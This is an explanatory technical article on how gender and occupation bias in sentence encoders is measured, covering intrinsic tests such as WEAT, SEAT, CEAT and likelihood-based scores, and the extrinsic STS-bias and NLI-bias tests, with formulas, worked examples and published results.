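# Intrinsic and extrinsic measures of bias in sentence encoders: the STS-bias and NLI-bias tests

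## What does it mean to measure bias in a sentence encoder?

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers that other software can use to compare, sort or classify text. Suppose a system built on such a model rates "A nurse is walking" as closer in meaning to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking". The sentence doesn't give the nurse's gender, so the gap between the ratings comes from the model, most likely from an association between nursing and women in its training text. Researchers in natural language processing call a gap like this a bias. They look for it either directly in the encoder's numbers or in the output of a system that uses the encoder. Since about 2020, much of their work on bias has examined whether the two approaches agree.

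### Vectors, and what software does with them

The technical name for the list of numbers is a vector. Each encoder produces vectors of one length, however long the sentence. Of two encoders that *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compares in document search, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gives 384 numbers per text and bge-m3 gives 1,024. The individual numbers rarely mean anything to a reader. The useful information lies in the direction of the vector, pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions: a good encoder gives sentences of similar meaning arrows that point in similar directions. The usual gauge is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

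$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and vectors that point in opposite directions score −1.

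Some products do little more than compare an encoder's vectors. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, describes recruitment software that places CVs and job advertisements in one vector space and ranks candidates by closeness. Any link between gender and occupation in the vectors affects every ranking before the recruiter's own rules apply.

Comparing vectors directly is also very fast. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) considered how long it takes to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. BERT, the 2018 Google model used in most of the early bias experiments, normally takes both sentences of a pair as one input, so it must run 49,995,000 times, which takes about 65 hours on a graphics processor. Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT that encodes each sentence separately, took about 5 seconds to compute the vectors and a hundredth of a second to compute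 the cosines.

The slower method lets a model learn a particular task. Developers add a small task layer on top of the encoder and train both on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) did this in the standard way. They joined the two sentences of each pair into one input and took the vector that the model produced for a special marker at the start. A final layer turned that vector into a probability for each possible label. Training adjusted the weights of both the new layer and the encoder to reduce prediction errors. The encoder inside a fine-tuned system is therefore slightly different from the one its developers downloaded, and a bias score for one may not hold for the other.

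### Rating similarity and judging entailment

Semantic textual similarity (STS) is the task of rating how alike two sentences are in meaning. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) gives human raters a scale from 0 for no overlap to 5 for equivalence. "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" score 5. "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" score 2, because they share some details but describe different events. A sentence about a dog running through snow and one about a racing driver in the mud score 0.

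Cer and colleagues also assembled the STS Benchmark (STS-B) from six years of English data from STS competitions. It is now the standard English dataset for the task and holds 8,628 sentence pairs from news, image captions and web forums: 5,749 for training, 1,500 for development and 1,379 for testing. A system does well on STS-B when its scores correlate with the human scores.

The vectors of an unmodified BERT match human ratings of sentence similarity poorly. Reimers and Gurevych report rank correlations with those ratings on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Averaging BERT's output vectors and taking cosines gave 46, and using the vector of the start marker gave under 17. Sentence-BERT reached 77 without any training on STS data, and a BERT fine-tuned on STS-B reached 84. Cosines between vectors not trained for comparison are thus a weak guide to meaning, which is some reason to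 be careful with bias scores computed from them.

Natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognising textual entailment, sorts sentence pairs into categories instead of scoring them by degree. Given a premise sentence, a model must decide whether it entails a second sentence (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Two large datasets dominate the training of such models. One is the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs and is described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). To build it, the researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption without the photo and had them write one hypothesis for each label. In the instructions, the example caption "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral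 towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which might be true of the same scene.

Captions cover a narrow range of English, so *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre NLI corpus, or MNLI. It contains another 433,000 pairs from ten kinds of speech and writing, including telephone calls, government documents and fiction. One example pairs "I am a lacto-vegetarian" with "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The official label is neutral, though one annotator chose entailment.

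That disagreement is fairly typical. When Bowman and colleagues had several people label the same SNLI pairs, they measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Contradiction scored 0.77, entailment 0.72 and neutral only 0.60. The entailment test for bias always counts neutral, the label people agree on least, as the right answer.

### What the tests count as bias

Each task has given rise to a bias test. STS-bias comes from Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, and repeats the comparison of nurse, woman and man for many occupations and activities. NLI-bias comes from Dev, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, and checks whether a model draws conclusions about gender from an occupation. In one of their examples the premise is "The driver owns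 a cabinet". An NLI model of the time gave entailment the highest probability, 0.497, when the hypothesis was "The man owns a cabinet". With "woman" in place of "man" it gave contradiction 0.654. Neutral is correct in both cases, because a driver can be either. (The names vary between papers: STS-bias is also Bias-STS-B, and NLI-bias is also Bias-NLI or BiasNLI.)

Both tests are still in use. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) evaluates a method for reducing bias using NLI-bias and a variant of STS-bias, among other measures. In this variant, the similarity score for a pair of sentences should stay the same when their gendered words are changed.

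In these tests, bias means a difference in a model's output that is associated with a social group and not justified by the text. A single odd rating is weak evidence of bias, since models also make ordinary mistakes with gendered words. Cer and colleagues give the example of "There is a young girl" and "There is a young boy with the woman". Human raters scored the pair's similarity at 1.0, while five of the best systems of 2017 scored it between 1.9 and 3.9, apparently because "woman" made the second sentence seem closer in meaning to the first. No stereotype explains this error. Both bias tests therefore combine results over many sentences and occupations.

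Equal treatment is not obviously the correct answer, because most nurses in the United States are women and "woman" is therefore a reasonable guess. Webster and colleagues argue that predictions should rest on the evidence in the input and not mainly on correlations learned beforehand. The rules of the entailment task support this view, since a hypothesis counts as entailed only if it is definitely true given the premise, and a nurse may be a man.

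The similarity task has no such rule. Cer and colleagues even count the human ratings' use of world knowledge as a strength. A rater who put the nurse slightly closer to the woman would not break any instruction. STS-bias adds a norm by requiring equal ratings. This norm is easy to defend for software that ranks job applicants, but a failure on STS-bias is not plainly an error in the way that a wrong entailment label is.

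The word "bias" covers much more than this. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, cite an earlier survey which found that papers used it for stereotyping, questionable correlations in a model's behaviour, and the unfair distribution of jobs or money, often with little explanation. Webster and colleagues call their own results "gendered correlations" instead, arguing that bias and fairness are subjective and differ between cultures. Their caution is sensible, because STS-bias and NLI-bias detect an association, and whether it harms anyone depends on what the model is used for.

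The range of groups is also narrow. Dev and colleagues built entailment tests for nationality and religion as well, but most work with either test covers only occupations and two genders. Gender and occupation are a popular pairing in general, accounting for 17% of all bias benchmarks in a count quoted by Lum and colleagues. Lum and colleagues also kept to two genders, for consistency with earlier studies, and acknowledged the limitation.

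### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

STS-bias and NLI-bias are extrinsic measures, which compute a bias score from a model's outputs on a task. An intrinsic measure computes its score directly from the model's vectors or word probabilities. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with two pictures. One is a map of word vectors in which male words lie nearer to words for careers and science, and female words nearer to words for family. The other shows a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. It correctly links "he" to a farmer but makes a mistake when the farmer is "she".

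The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic measures was clearest for older models that gave each word one permanent vector. Lum and colleagues explain that it has since blurred. A researcher can measure the probability that a model continues "accountant is" with a male word, which seems like an intrinsic measure. Having the model complete the phrase thousands of times and counting the male words seems more like testing it on a task, but the result will be nearly the same.

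For sentence encoders, STS-bias can be a borderline case between intrinsic and extrinsic measures. If a product rates similarity by taking the cosine of two vectors, its output depends only on the encoder's geometry, so running STS-bias on that product is close to an intrinsic measure. If the product adds a fine-tuned layer, its output also depends on that layer, and the test is no longer as close to an intrinsic measure.

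Intrinsic measures appeal mostly for practical reasons. *MABEL* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes them as fast and needing little computing power, but hard to interpret. Extrinsic measures are easier to interpret and closer to real harms, but they take more time and computing power, so researchers run them less often. Researchers have to find labelled data and fine-tune the model on each task, and one run may not be enough. Webster and colleagues trained every system five times from different random starts because fine-tuning on small datasets gives unstable results.

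A company that offers one encoder to hundreds of customers cannot test every product they will build with it. Testing the encoder alone would be enough if a low bias score there meant low bias everywhere else. Kaneko and colleagues note that such a check is attractive for models designed as general-purpose representations of text, and that intrinsic scores often determine whether a model goes into use. People who try to remove bias from an encoder before release similarly hope that every system built on it will start out fairer.

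All of this depends on intrinsic scores predicting extrinsic ones. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no earlier research confirming that less bias in the vectors means less bias in applications, yet they counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that relied on the best-known intrinsic tests. They feared this reliance could lead to misleading claims of fairness and effort spent on the wrong problem. Worse, in their view, the field could come to believe it was making more progress than it was.

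## How do intrinsic measures score the encoder itself?

The best-known intrinsic measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), is older than BERT. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, designed it for word embeddings, models that store one fixed vector for each word. They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, a psychology experiment in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. People sort faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of association. WEAT uses the cosine similarity between word vectors instead of speed. Some later researchers adapted WEAT for sentence encoders, while others used the probabilities that a model assigns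 to words instead of vectors.

### WEAT step by step

WEAT uses four lists of words. Two of them, $X$ and $Y$, contain equal numbers of target words, such as jobs stereotyped as male and jobs stereotyped as female. The other two, $A$ and $B$, contain attribute words, such as male words (man, he, son) and female words (woman, she, daughter). Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took almost all their lists from published studies, which left them little room to pick words that suited the result.

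Every target word $w$ gets a score, which is its average cosine with the words in $A$ minus its average cosine with the words in $B$:

$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

If $A$ holds the male words, a positive score means that the job lies closer to them than to the female words. The effect size $d$ then compares the two lists of jobs:

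$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{s}_X$ is the average score of the words in $X$, $\bar{s}_Y$ is the average for $Y$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the scores together.

Suppose "carpenter" scores 0.10 and "mechanic" 0.06, while "nurse" scores −0.08 and "librarian" −0.04. The two pairs average 0.08 and −0.06, so the gap is 0.14. The mean of all four scores is 0.01, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.0212. Dividing by three (one less than the number of words, as is usual for a sample) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.084. The effect size is 0.14 / 0.084, or about 1.67, which is about twice the 0.8 that psychologists conventionally call large.

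If all four scores are divided by ten, the gap shrinks to 0.014 and the standard deviation to 0.0084, but $d$ is still 1.67. So $d$ measures how cleanly the two lists separate relative to their spread, not how far apart they are. A debiasing method that cut every association by 90% would leave $d$ unchanged. $d$ also has a maximum. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues put it at 2, but with the sample formula and only four words it is about 1.73, so the invented example is already close to it.

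A permutation test shows whether chance could produce such a gap. The researcher pools the target words, splits the pool into two equal lists in every possible way, and counts the splits that give a gap at least as large as the observed one. Four words allow six splits, and only the original split reaches the observed gap, so the probability is one in six. Even a nearly maximal $d$ is not significant with lists this short. The published tests use at least eight words per list.

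Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran WEAT on GloVe, a set of word vectors built from 840 billion words and symbols of web text. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. The same comparison in 38,797 people had given an effect size of 0.72. The researchers warn against comparing such figures, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words, not people. They also scored each of 50 occupation words and found that its association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job in the United States. Much of what WEAT detects therefore accurately reflects the labour market.

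Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, so *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution in interpreting WEAT's results.

### From words to sentences

A model such as BERT gives "nurse" a different vector depending on the rest of the sentence. To handle this, May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, placed each word in several "semantically bleached" sentences, which add almost no other meaning, such as "This is Katie", "Katie is here" and "Katie is a person". Attribute words go into similar sentences, such as "There is love" and "This is evil". The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) then applies the WEAT formulas unchanged to the vectors of whole sentences. Using near-empty sentences should separate the encoder's associations with the word from its associations with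 the contexts where the word usually appears.

May and colleagues tested seven encoders. The simplest averages the GloVe vectors of a sentence's words. InferSent, GenSen and the Universal Sentence Encoder learned to produce one vector per sentence, partly from NLI data. The newest, ELMo, GPT and BERT, learned mainly by predicting words in running text. The researchers ran the original WEAT tests and added one for the "angry black woman" stereotype. The added test pairs names typical of black and white women with adjectives such as "loud" and "calm". The table gives effect sizes for four of the sentence-level tests.

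| Association | GloVe average | InferSent | GenSen | Universal Sentence Encoder | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.22 | 1.38 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| European and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.32 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male and female names with career and family | 1.74 | 1.69 | 1.63 | 0.83 | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
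| Angry black woman stereotype | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.05 | −0.19 | 0.52 | −0.07 | −0.17 |

SEAT detected much less bias in the newest encoders than in older ones, but May and colleagues strongly advised against concluding that the newest encoders were less biased. They argued that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence, and that nobody had done anything to remove bias from these models or their training text.

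Their other results gave more reason for doubt. One new test covered a double bind that psychologists have documented: people see women in male-typed jobs as less competent when their success is ambiguous, and as less likable when it is clear. For the association between men and competence, BERT's effect size was −0.81 with single words, 0.39 with near-empty sentences and 1.17 with sentences that described each person as an engineer. The sign of the result depended on the wording. (None of the three was significant after a correction for the large number of tests.)

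Tests of nearly the same stereotype also gave conflicting results. One test measures whether an encoder associates men with mathematics and women with the arts, and another replaces mathematics with science. BERT's $p$-value was 0.00001 for the mathematics test and 0.14 for the science test, while GPT's were 0.89 and 0.0001. May and colleagues concluded that the words in a list may not form one coherent concept for these encoders, so a result may not extend to other words or sentences. They suggested that the templates may carry more meaning than they appear to, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for such models.

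For BERT the second explanation is quite plausible. May and colleagues represented each sentence by the vector of BERT's start marker, and Reimers and Gurevych found that the cosines of those vectors correlate only weakly with human similarity ratings. But the vectors aren't pure noise, since BERT passed the harmless test with flowers and insects.

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) goes further and calls SEAT ineffective for BERT, because four of six SEAT tests showed no significant bias in a BERT model that earlier researchers had debiased. This is weak evidence by itself, since successful debiasing should produce the same result. But a test that cannot detect bias would also produce it, so SEAT alone cannot confirm that debiasing worked.

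### Natural sentences instead of templates

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced the templates with sentences that people had written. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) keeps the WEAT word lists and looks up each word in 500 million Reddit comments from 2014. The encoder processes the comments, and the researchers keep the word's vector, not the sentence's. Each word now has many vectors, so the number of combinations grows quickly. With five words in each of the four lists and two contexts per word, there are 1,048,576 ways to run the test.

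CEAT therefore draws one vector at random for each word, computes $d$, and repeats this 10,000 times. It pools the results into a combined effect size:

$$\text{CES} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, d_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the effect size in sample $i$, and $N$ is the number of samples. The weight $v_i$ is 1 divided by the sum of the within-sample and between-sample variances. The formula comes from meta-analysis, where statisticians use it to pool studies whose true effects may differ.

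When testing the association of male and female names with career and family, BERT's effect size was 0.92 in CEAT, compared with 0.08 in SEAT. The two experiments used different sizes of BERT as well as different vectors, so natural context may not account for the whole gap. ELMo's effect size differed even more, at −0.38 in SEAT and 1.27 in CEAT. Guo and Caliskan ranked ELMo as the most biased of their four models, ahead of BERT, GPT and GPT-2, although its SEAT scores were negative for both race and gender.

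CEAT scores also depend on which sentences the researcher draws. When Guo and Caliskan used one fixed set of sentences for all models instead of fresh random ones, BERT's career score fell from 0.92 to 0.41, and its score for science and arts changed sign, from −0.07 to 0.17. Both science scores had $p$-values below $10^{-30}$, but these are weak evidence because the researcher chooses how many samples to draw, and drawing more lowers the $p$-value. Five tests were significant with 10,000 samples but not with 1,000, though every score changed by less than 0.1.

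CEAT adds a measure of how much bias scores vary across contexts. GPT-2 had the lowest overall bias but the widest range of scores, so its low average includes sentences with strong associations in both directions. Guo and Caliskan acknowledge that Reddit comments also carry their writers' biases.

### Scores from word probabilities

Researchers can measure bias in masked language models without using cosines. BERT, for example, learned to predict hidden words, so a researcher can hide a word and read off the probability of each candidate. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which BERT assigns "He" a probability of 0.615 as the first word of a sentence ending "is a doctor". That number alone doesn't establish a bias about doctors, since "he" is a common way to begin any sentence. Kurita and colleagues (2019) correct for this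 by comparing the probability with the one BERT gives when the occupation is hidden too.

To score whole sentences, researchers use the pseudo-log-likelihood. For a sentence $S$ made up of tokens $w_1$ to $w_{|S|}$ (words or pieces of words), it is

$$\text{PLL}(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{|S|} \log P(w_i \mid S_{\setminus w_i}; \theta)$$

where $S_{\setminus w_i}$ is the sentence without token $w_i$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's learned weights. The model predicts each token in turn from all the others, and the logarithms of the probabilities add up to the score. A higher score means that the model finds the sentence more natural. The "pseudo" is there because the result is not a true probability of the sentence, which would build it up from left to right.

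Three bias measures adapt this idea. Kaneko and colleagues explain them with the sentences "John completed his PhD in machine learning" and "Mary completed her PhD in machine learning". The modified tokens $M$ are "John" and "his" in the first sentence and "Mary" and "her" in the second. The unmodified tokens $U$ are "completed", "PhD", "in", "machine" and "learning" in both.

The StereoSet score predicts the modified tokens from the unmodified ones:

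$$\text{SSS}(S) = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{w \in M} \log P(w \mid U; \theta)$$

If the model gives "John" a probability of 0.01 and "his" 0.50, but "Mary" 0.004 and "her" 0.30, the average log probabilities are −2.65 and −3.36, so John's sentence scores higher. But the model may give "John" a higher probability only because the name was more frequent in its training text, not because the sentence mentions a PhD.

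The CrowS-Pairs score reverses the prediction to avoid this problem:

$$\text{CPS}(S) = \sum_{w \in U} \log P(w \mid U_{\setminus w}, M; \theta)$$

The names and pronouns stay visible, and the model predicts the five shared words one at a time. John's sentence scores higher if "machine", "PhD" and the other shared words are easier to predict with "John" and "his" than with "Mary" and "her". The scores don't need to be divided by the number of words, because the model predicts the same words in both sentences.

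Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Unmasking the Mask*, objected that hiding a word takes away information and changes the context at every step. Software that uses BERT to represent a text usually hides nothing. Their own measure, All Unmasked Likelihood with Attention weights (AULA), therefore shows the model the complete sentence and has it predict every token:

$$\text{AULA}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i=1}^{|S|} \alpha_i \log P(w_i \mid S; \theta)$$

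The weight $\alpha_i$ is the average attention the model gives to token $i$, so articles and prepositions count for less. The model can fail to predict a word that is visible in its input, because it compresses the sentence on the way to its output. BERT recovered only 83% of the tokens in the CrowS-Pairs data.

### From pairs to one bias score

Each formula scores one sentence. Kaneko and colleagues turn these into a single bias score for a model by counting the pairs in which the stereotypical sentence $S^{st}$ beats the anti-stereotypical one $S^{at}$:

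$$\left( \frac{100}{N} \sum_{(S^{st},\, S^{at})} \mathbb{I}\big(f(S^{st}) > f(S^{at})\big) \right) - 50$$

Here $f$ is any of the three measures, $N$ is the number of pairs, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A model that favours the stereotype in 60% of pairs scores 10, and a model with no overall preference scores 0. As with $d$ in WEAT, the score does not show the absolute size of the preference, because a slight preference within a pair counts as much as a strong one.

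A model that chose at random would also get a percentage-minus-50 score of 0. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) addresses this problem with a dataset of 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion, written by crowd workers in the United States. Each item offers a stereotype, an anti-stereotype and an unrelated option. In "Girls tend to be more … than boys", the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". The missing word here describes the group, whereas the words that change between John's sentence and Mary's identify the person's gender. A model that often chooses unrelated options such as "fish" gets a low language modelling score. Nadeem and colleagues multiply that score by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as the model's preferences become one-sided, so random choice earns 50 out of 100 instead of full marks.

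CrowS-Pairs, released by Nangia and colleagues in 2020, has 1,508 pairs of sentences on nine types of bias, and 262 of the pairs concern gender. Kaneko and Bollegala scored three models on it and on 2,106 StereoSet items. Their results, with 50 subtracted, were as follows:

| Model | CrowS-Pairs score | AULA on CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet score | AULA on StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 8.62 | 4.05 | 7.26 | 1.38 |
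| RoBERTa | 15.45 | 9.48 | 11.97 | 5.98 |
| ALBERT | 10.41 | 3.05 | 8.88 | 8.31 |

All the scores are positive, so each model leans towards stereotypes by every measure, but the ranking of the models depends on the measure. On CrowS-Pairs, ALBERT is more biased than BERT by the older score and less biased by AULA. On StereoSet, the most biased model is RoBERTa by the older score and ALBERT by AULA. A developer choosing the least biased of the three would pick a different model depending on the column.

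The gap is even wider for gender alone. On the same 255 StereoSet items about gender, BERT scores 13.14 by the StereoSet score and −1.37 by AULA. Chance alone typically moves the result by about 3 points with that many items, so BERT shows a clear gender bias by the StereoSet score and none by AULA.

Kaneko and Bollegala argue that AULA is right and the older scores exaggerate. They point out that when BERT filled the blanks in StereoSet, its top guess matched one of the two listed answers only 2% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because "The chess player was …" has many sensible endings, and comparing two of them may still be informative. Their control experiment is stronger. They hid every word in the CrowS-Pairs sentences, so the model could rely only on general word frequency. RoBERTa still favoured the stereotypical sentence in 65% of the pairs that they class as biased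 towards advantaged groups, and in 37% of those biased towards disadvantaged groups. Word frequency can evidently produce scores that look like social bias.

They also report that AULA agrees best with human raters, who judged whether each CrowS-Pairs item expresses a bias. This agreement doesn't establish that AULA measures the model's bias accurately, because the raters judged the sentences, not the model.

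Other researchers have continued to use these measures. *Robust Evaluation Measures for Evaluating Social Biases in Masked Language Models* (2024) uses the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores as baselines for newer measures, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes StereoSet as foundational for work on large language models. However, a 2021 review by Blodgett and colleagues, cited by Delobelle and colleagues, found ambiguities, unstated assumptions and errors in both datasets.

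### Do the vector measures agree with one another?

Delobelle and colleagues examined how much the results of tests like SEAT depend on choices that should not matter. Looking only at gender and occupation, they drew 20 random subsets of ten jobs each from lists of typically male and typically female jobs, and scored each subset in several ways. If two versions of a test measure the same bias, their scores should correlate across the subsets.

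The templates failed this check. With the start-marker vector, the correlations between scores from near-empty templates were often very weak and sometimes negative. "There is the …" and "The … is there" contain the same words in a different order, yet their scores had a slight negative correlation.

Delobelle and colleagues also measured how empty the templates are by comparing the words the model predicts for the blank in each one. They used relative entropy, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. Compared with "This is the …", the template "That is the …" scored 0.70, "The … is a person" scored 2.35, and "The … is an engineer" scored 4.70. The near-empty templates are emptier than ordinary sentences, but they are not interchangeable, because the model's predictions still differ between them.

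Scores also depended on which vector represented the word. Researchers have used the start marker's vector, the average over all the word's pieces, its first piece alone, or an average over the model's early layers, with or without a template around the word. Scores from the start marker correlated only weakly with scores from the other options. The word's own vector gave more stable results across templates. Tan and Celis had recommended that vector in 2019 in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, arguing that sentence vectors can lead researchers to underestimate bias.

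In a 2021 study, Antoniak and Mimno showed that the choice of words for the lists, known as seed words, can heavily change the bias that a test measures. Delobelle and colleagues rely on this study and ran no new experiment on seed words.

One weakness of the subset method is that random draws from the same job lists may differ little in their true level of bias, in which case even two sound measures would correlate weakly. That could explain some of the low correlations, but not why the word's own vector gave steadier results on the same kind of data.

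Delobelle and colleagues advise researchers to avoid most measures that work directly on vectors, and suggest probability-based ones such as Kurita's or DisCo. They make an exception for Tan and Celis's method, which tracked bias in one occupation-prediction task fairly well. DisCo, which comes from the same paper by Webster and colleagues as STS-bias, puts names or occupation words into templates such as "… likes to …" and counts how many of the model's top three completions differ between genders. Delobelle and colleagues also recommend testing for bias on real tasks, whichever measure is used.

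## How is a sentence similarity dataset turned into a bias test?

STS-B has no labels for bias, so Webster and colleagues turned it into a bias test by keeping some of its sentences, ignoring the human ratings, and comparing a model's ratings with one another. Later researchers have applied this method and scored its results in different ways, so two papers can report STS-bias scores for BERT that measure quite different things.

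### Building the sentence pairs

Webster and colleagues collected the sentences in the test portion of STS-B that begin with "A man" or "A woman". They report 276 such sentences, about a tenth of the total. They turned each one into a template by replacing the person with a gap, so "A man is walking" becomes "A … is walking".

The STS-bias test excludes sentences with more than one gendered word, counting pronouns as gendered. To take an invented example, if "A woman is brushing her hair" were a template, putting in an occupation would give "A nurse is brushing her hair", and "her" would reveal the nurse's gender. A model would then be right to rate the sentence as more similar to one about a woman than to one about a man, but the test would count this as bias.

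The occupations come from Winogender, a 2018 test of whether a model links pronouns to the right person. Winogender has 60 one-word occupations, 50 of which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had already used with WEAT. For every template and occupation, Webster and colleagues formed two sentence pairs. Each pair contains the sentence with the occupation and a copy that replaces the occupation with "man" in one pair and "woman" in the other.

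A model fine-tuned on the training portion of STS-B rates the similarity of each pair. The sentence about the occupation is the same in both pairs, so any gap between the ratings comes from the words "man" and "woman". No human has rated these pairs, and the test doesn't need human ratings because it checks only whether the model's two ratings are equal.

Webster and colleagues don't make clear whether 276 is the number of sentences before or after discarding. The test has 276 × 60 = 16,560 comparisons, each with two ratings, if 276 is the count after discarding, and an unknown number fewer if it is the count before.

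### The original score

For each occupation $o$, let $g_o$ be the gap between the two ratings, averaged over the $T$ templates:

$$g_o = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ s(\text{woman}_t, o_t) - s(\text{man}_t, o_t) \big]$$

Here $s$ is the model's similarity rating, $\text{woman}_t$ is template $t$ with "woman" in the gap, and $o_t$ is the same template with the occupation. A positive gap means that the model places the occupation closer to the woman. (Webster and colleagues don't spell out the averaging, but Kaneko and colleagues describe the method as using one score per profession.)

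The bias score is the Pearson correlation $r$ between these gaps and $p_o$, the percentage of women in each occupation according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics:

$$r = \frac{\sum_o (g_o - \bar{g})(p_o - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_o (g_o - \bar{g})^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_o (p_o - \bar{p})^2}}$$

The bars mark averages over all occupations. $r$ is 1 if the gap rises in a straight line with the percentage of women, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. A negative value means the model places occupations with many women closer to the man. With 60 occupations, unrelated numbers would give an $r$ above 0.25 or below −0.25 about one time in twenty.

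Equal ratings are the stated ideal, but $r$ tests only whether the gaps follow the American labour market. If a model strongly associated women with an occupation in which half the workers were men, that association would not raise $r$ and would probably lower it. New figures from the Bureau would also change the score, even if the model stayed the same.

The American figures make STS-bias less useful outside the United States. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, criticises several occupation datasets, including Winogender, for drawing on US labour data while serving as general benchmarks for English everywhere. STS-bias takes its occupations from Winogender and its percentages from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the criticism applies to it too.

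### The first results

The table gives the average $r$ that Webster and colleagues found for each model, with its standard deviation over five training runs. Task accuracy is the correlation between a model's ratings and human ratings on ordinary STS-B pairs from the development set.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | STS-bias, $r$ | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT Base | 12 | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.90 |
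| ALBERT Large | 18 | 0.64 ± 0.06 | 0.91 |
| BERT Small | 29 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.87 |
| BERT Medium | 42 | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 0.88 |
| BERT Base | 110 | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.89 |
| BERT Large | 334 | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.89 |

All six correlations are far above what chance would produce. A linear fit to the labour figures accounts for 27% to 41% of the variation in the gaps ($r^2$). The rest comes from noise or from associations that don't track the percentage of women. The models have nearly the same accuracy, so their order could not have been predicted from it.

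Webster and colleagues judged BERT substantially better than ALBERT on this test. That judgment is too strong for the two Base models, because the difference of 0.05 is smaller than the standard deviation of either model's runs. The difference between the Large models is more convincing, because it is larger, at 0.08, and their runs vary less. Webster and colleagues found no systematic trend with model size.

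The same paper tested pronoun resolution on Winogender, again using the correlation with women's share of each occupation. ALBERT Base scored 0.28 and ALBERT Large 0.50, although the two were equally accurate. Of the four Base and Large models, ALBERT Base had the lowest bias with pronouns and the joint highest with sentence similarity. So two extrinsic measures can rank models differently even when they use the same occupations and labour statistics. This may be partly because the researchers fine-tuned the whole model for STS-B, but kept the encoder fixed for the pronoun task and trained only a small network on top.

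DisCo, the intrinsic measure in the same paper, also disagreed with STS-bias. BERT Large had the highest score of the four models on the version of DisCo with gendered nouns, 1.0, but the lowest on STS-bias. ALBERT Large scored 0.0 on that version of DisCo. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but the results gave an early reason to doubt that one kind of measure could substitute for the other.

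### Measuring the size of the gap

A correlation says nothing about how large the gaps are. Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, dropped the labour statistics and averaged the absolute differences between the ratings:

$$D = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| s_i^{\text{man}} - s_i^{\text{woman}} \right|$$

Each $i$ is one combination of a template and an occupation, and $N$ is the number of combinations. If the model gives equal ratings everywhere, $D$ is 0. BERT Base scored 0.313.

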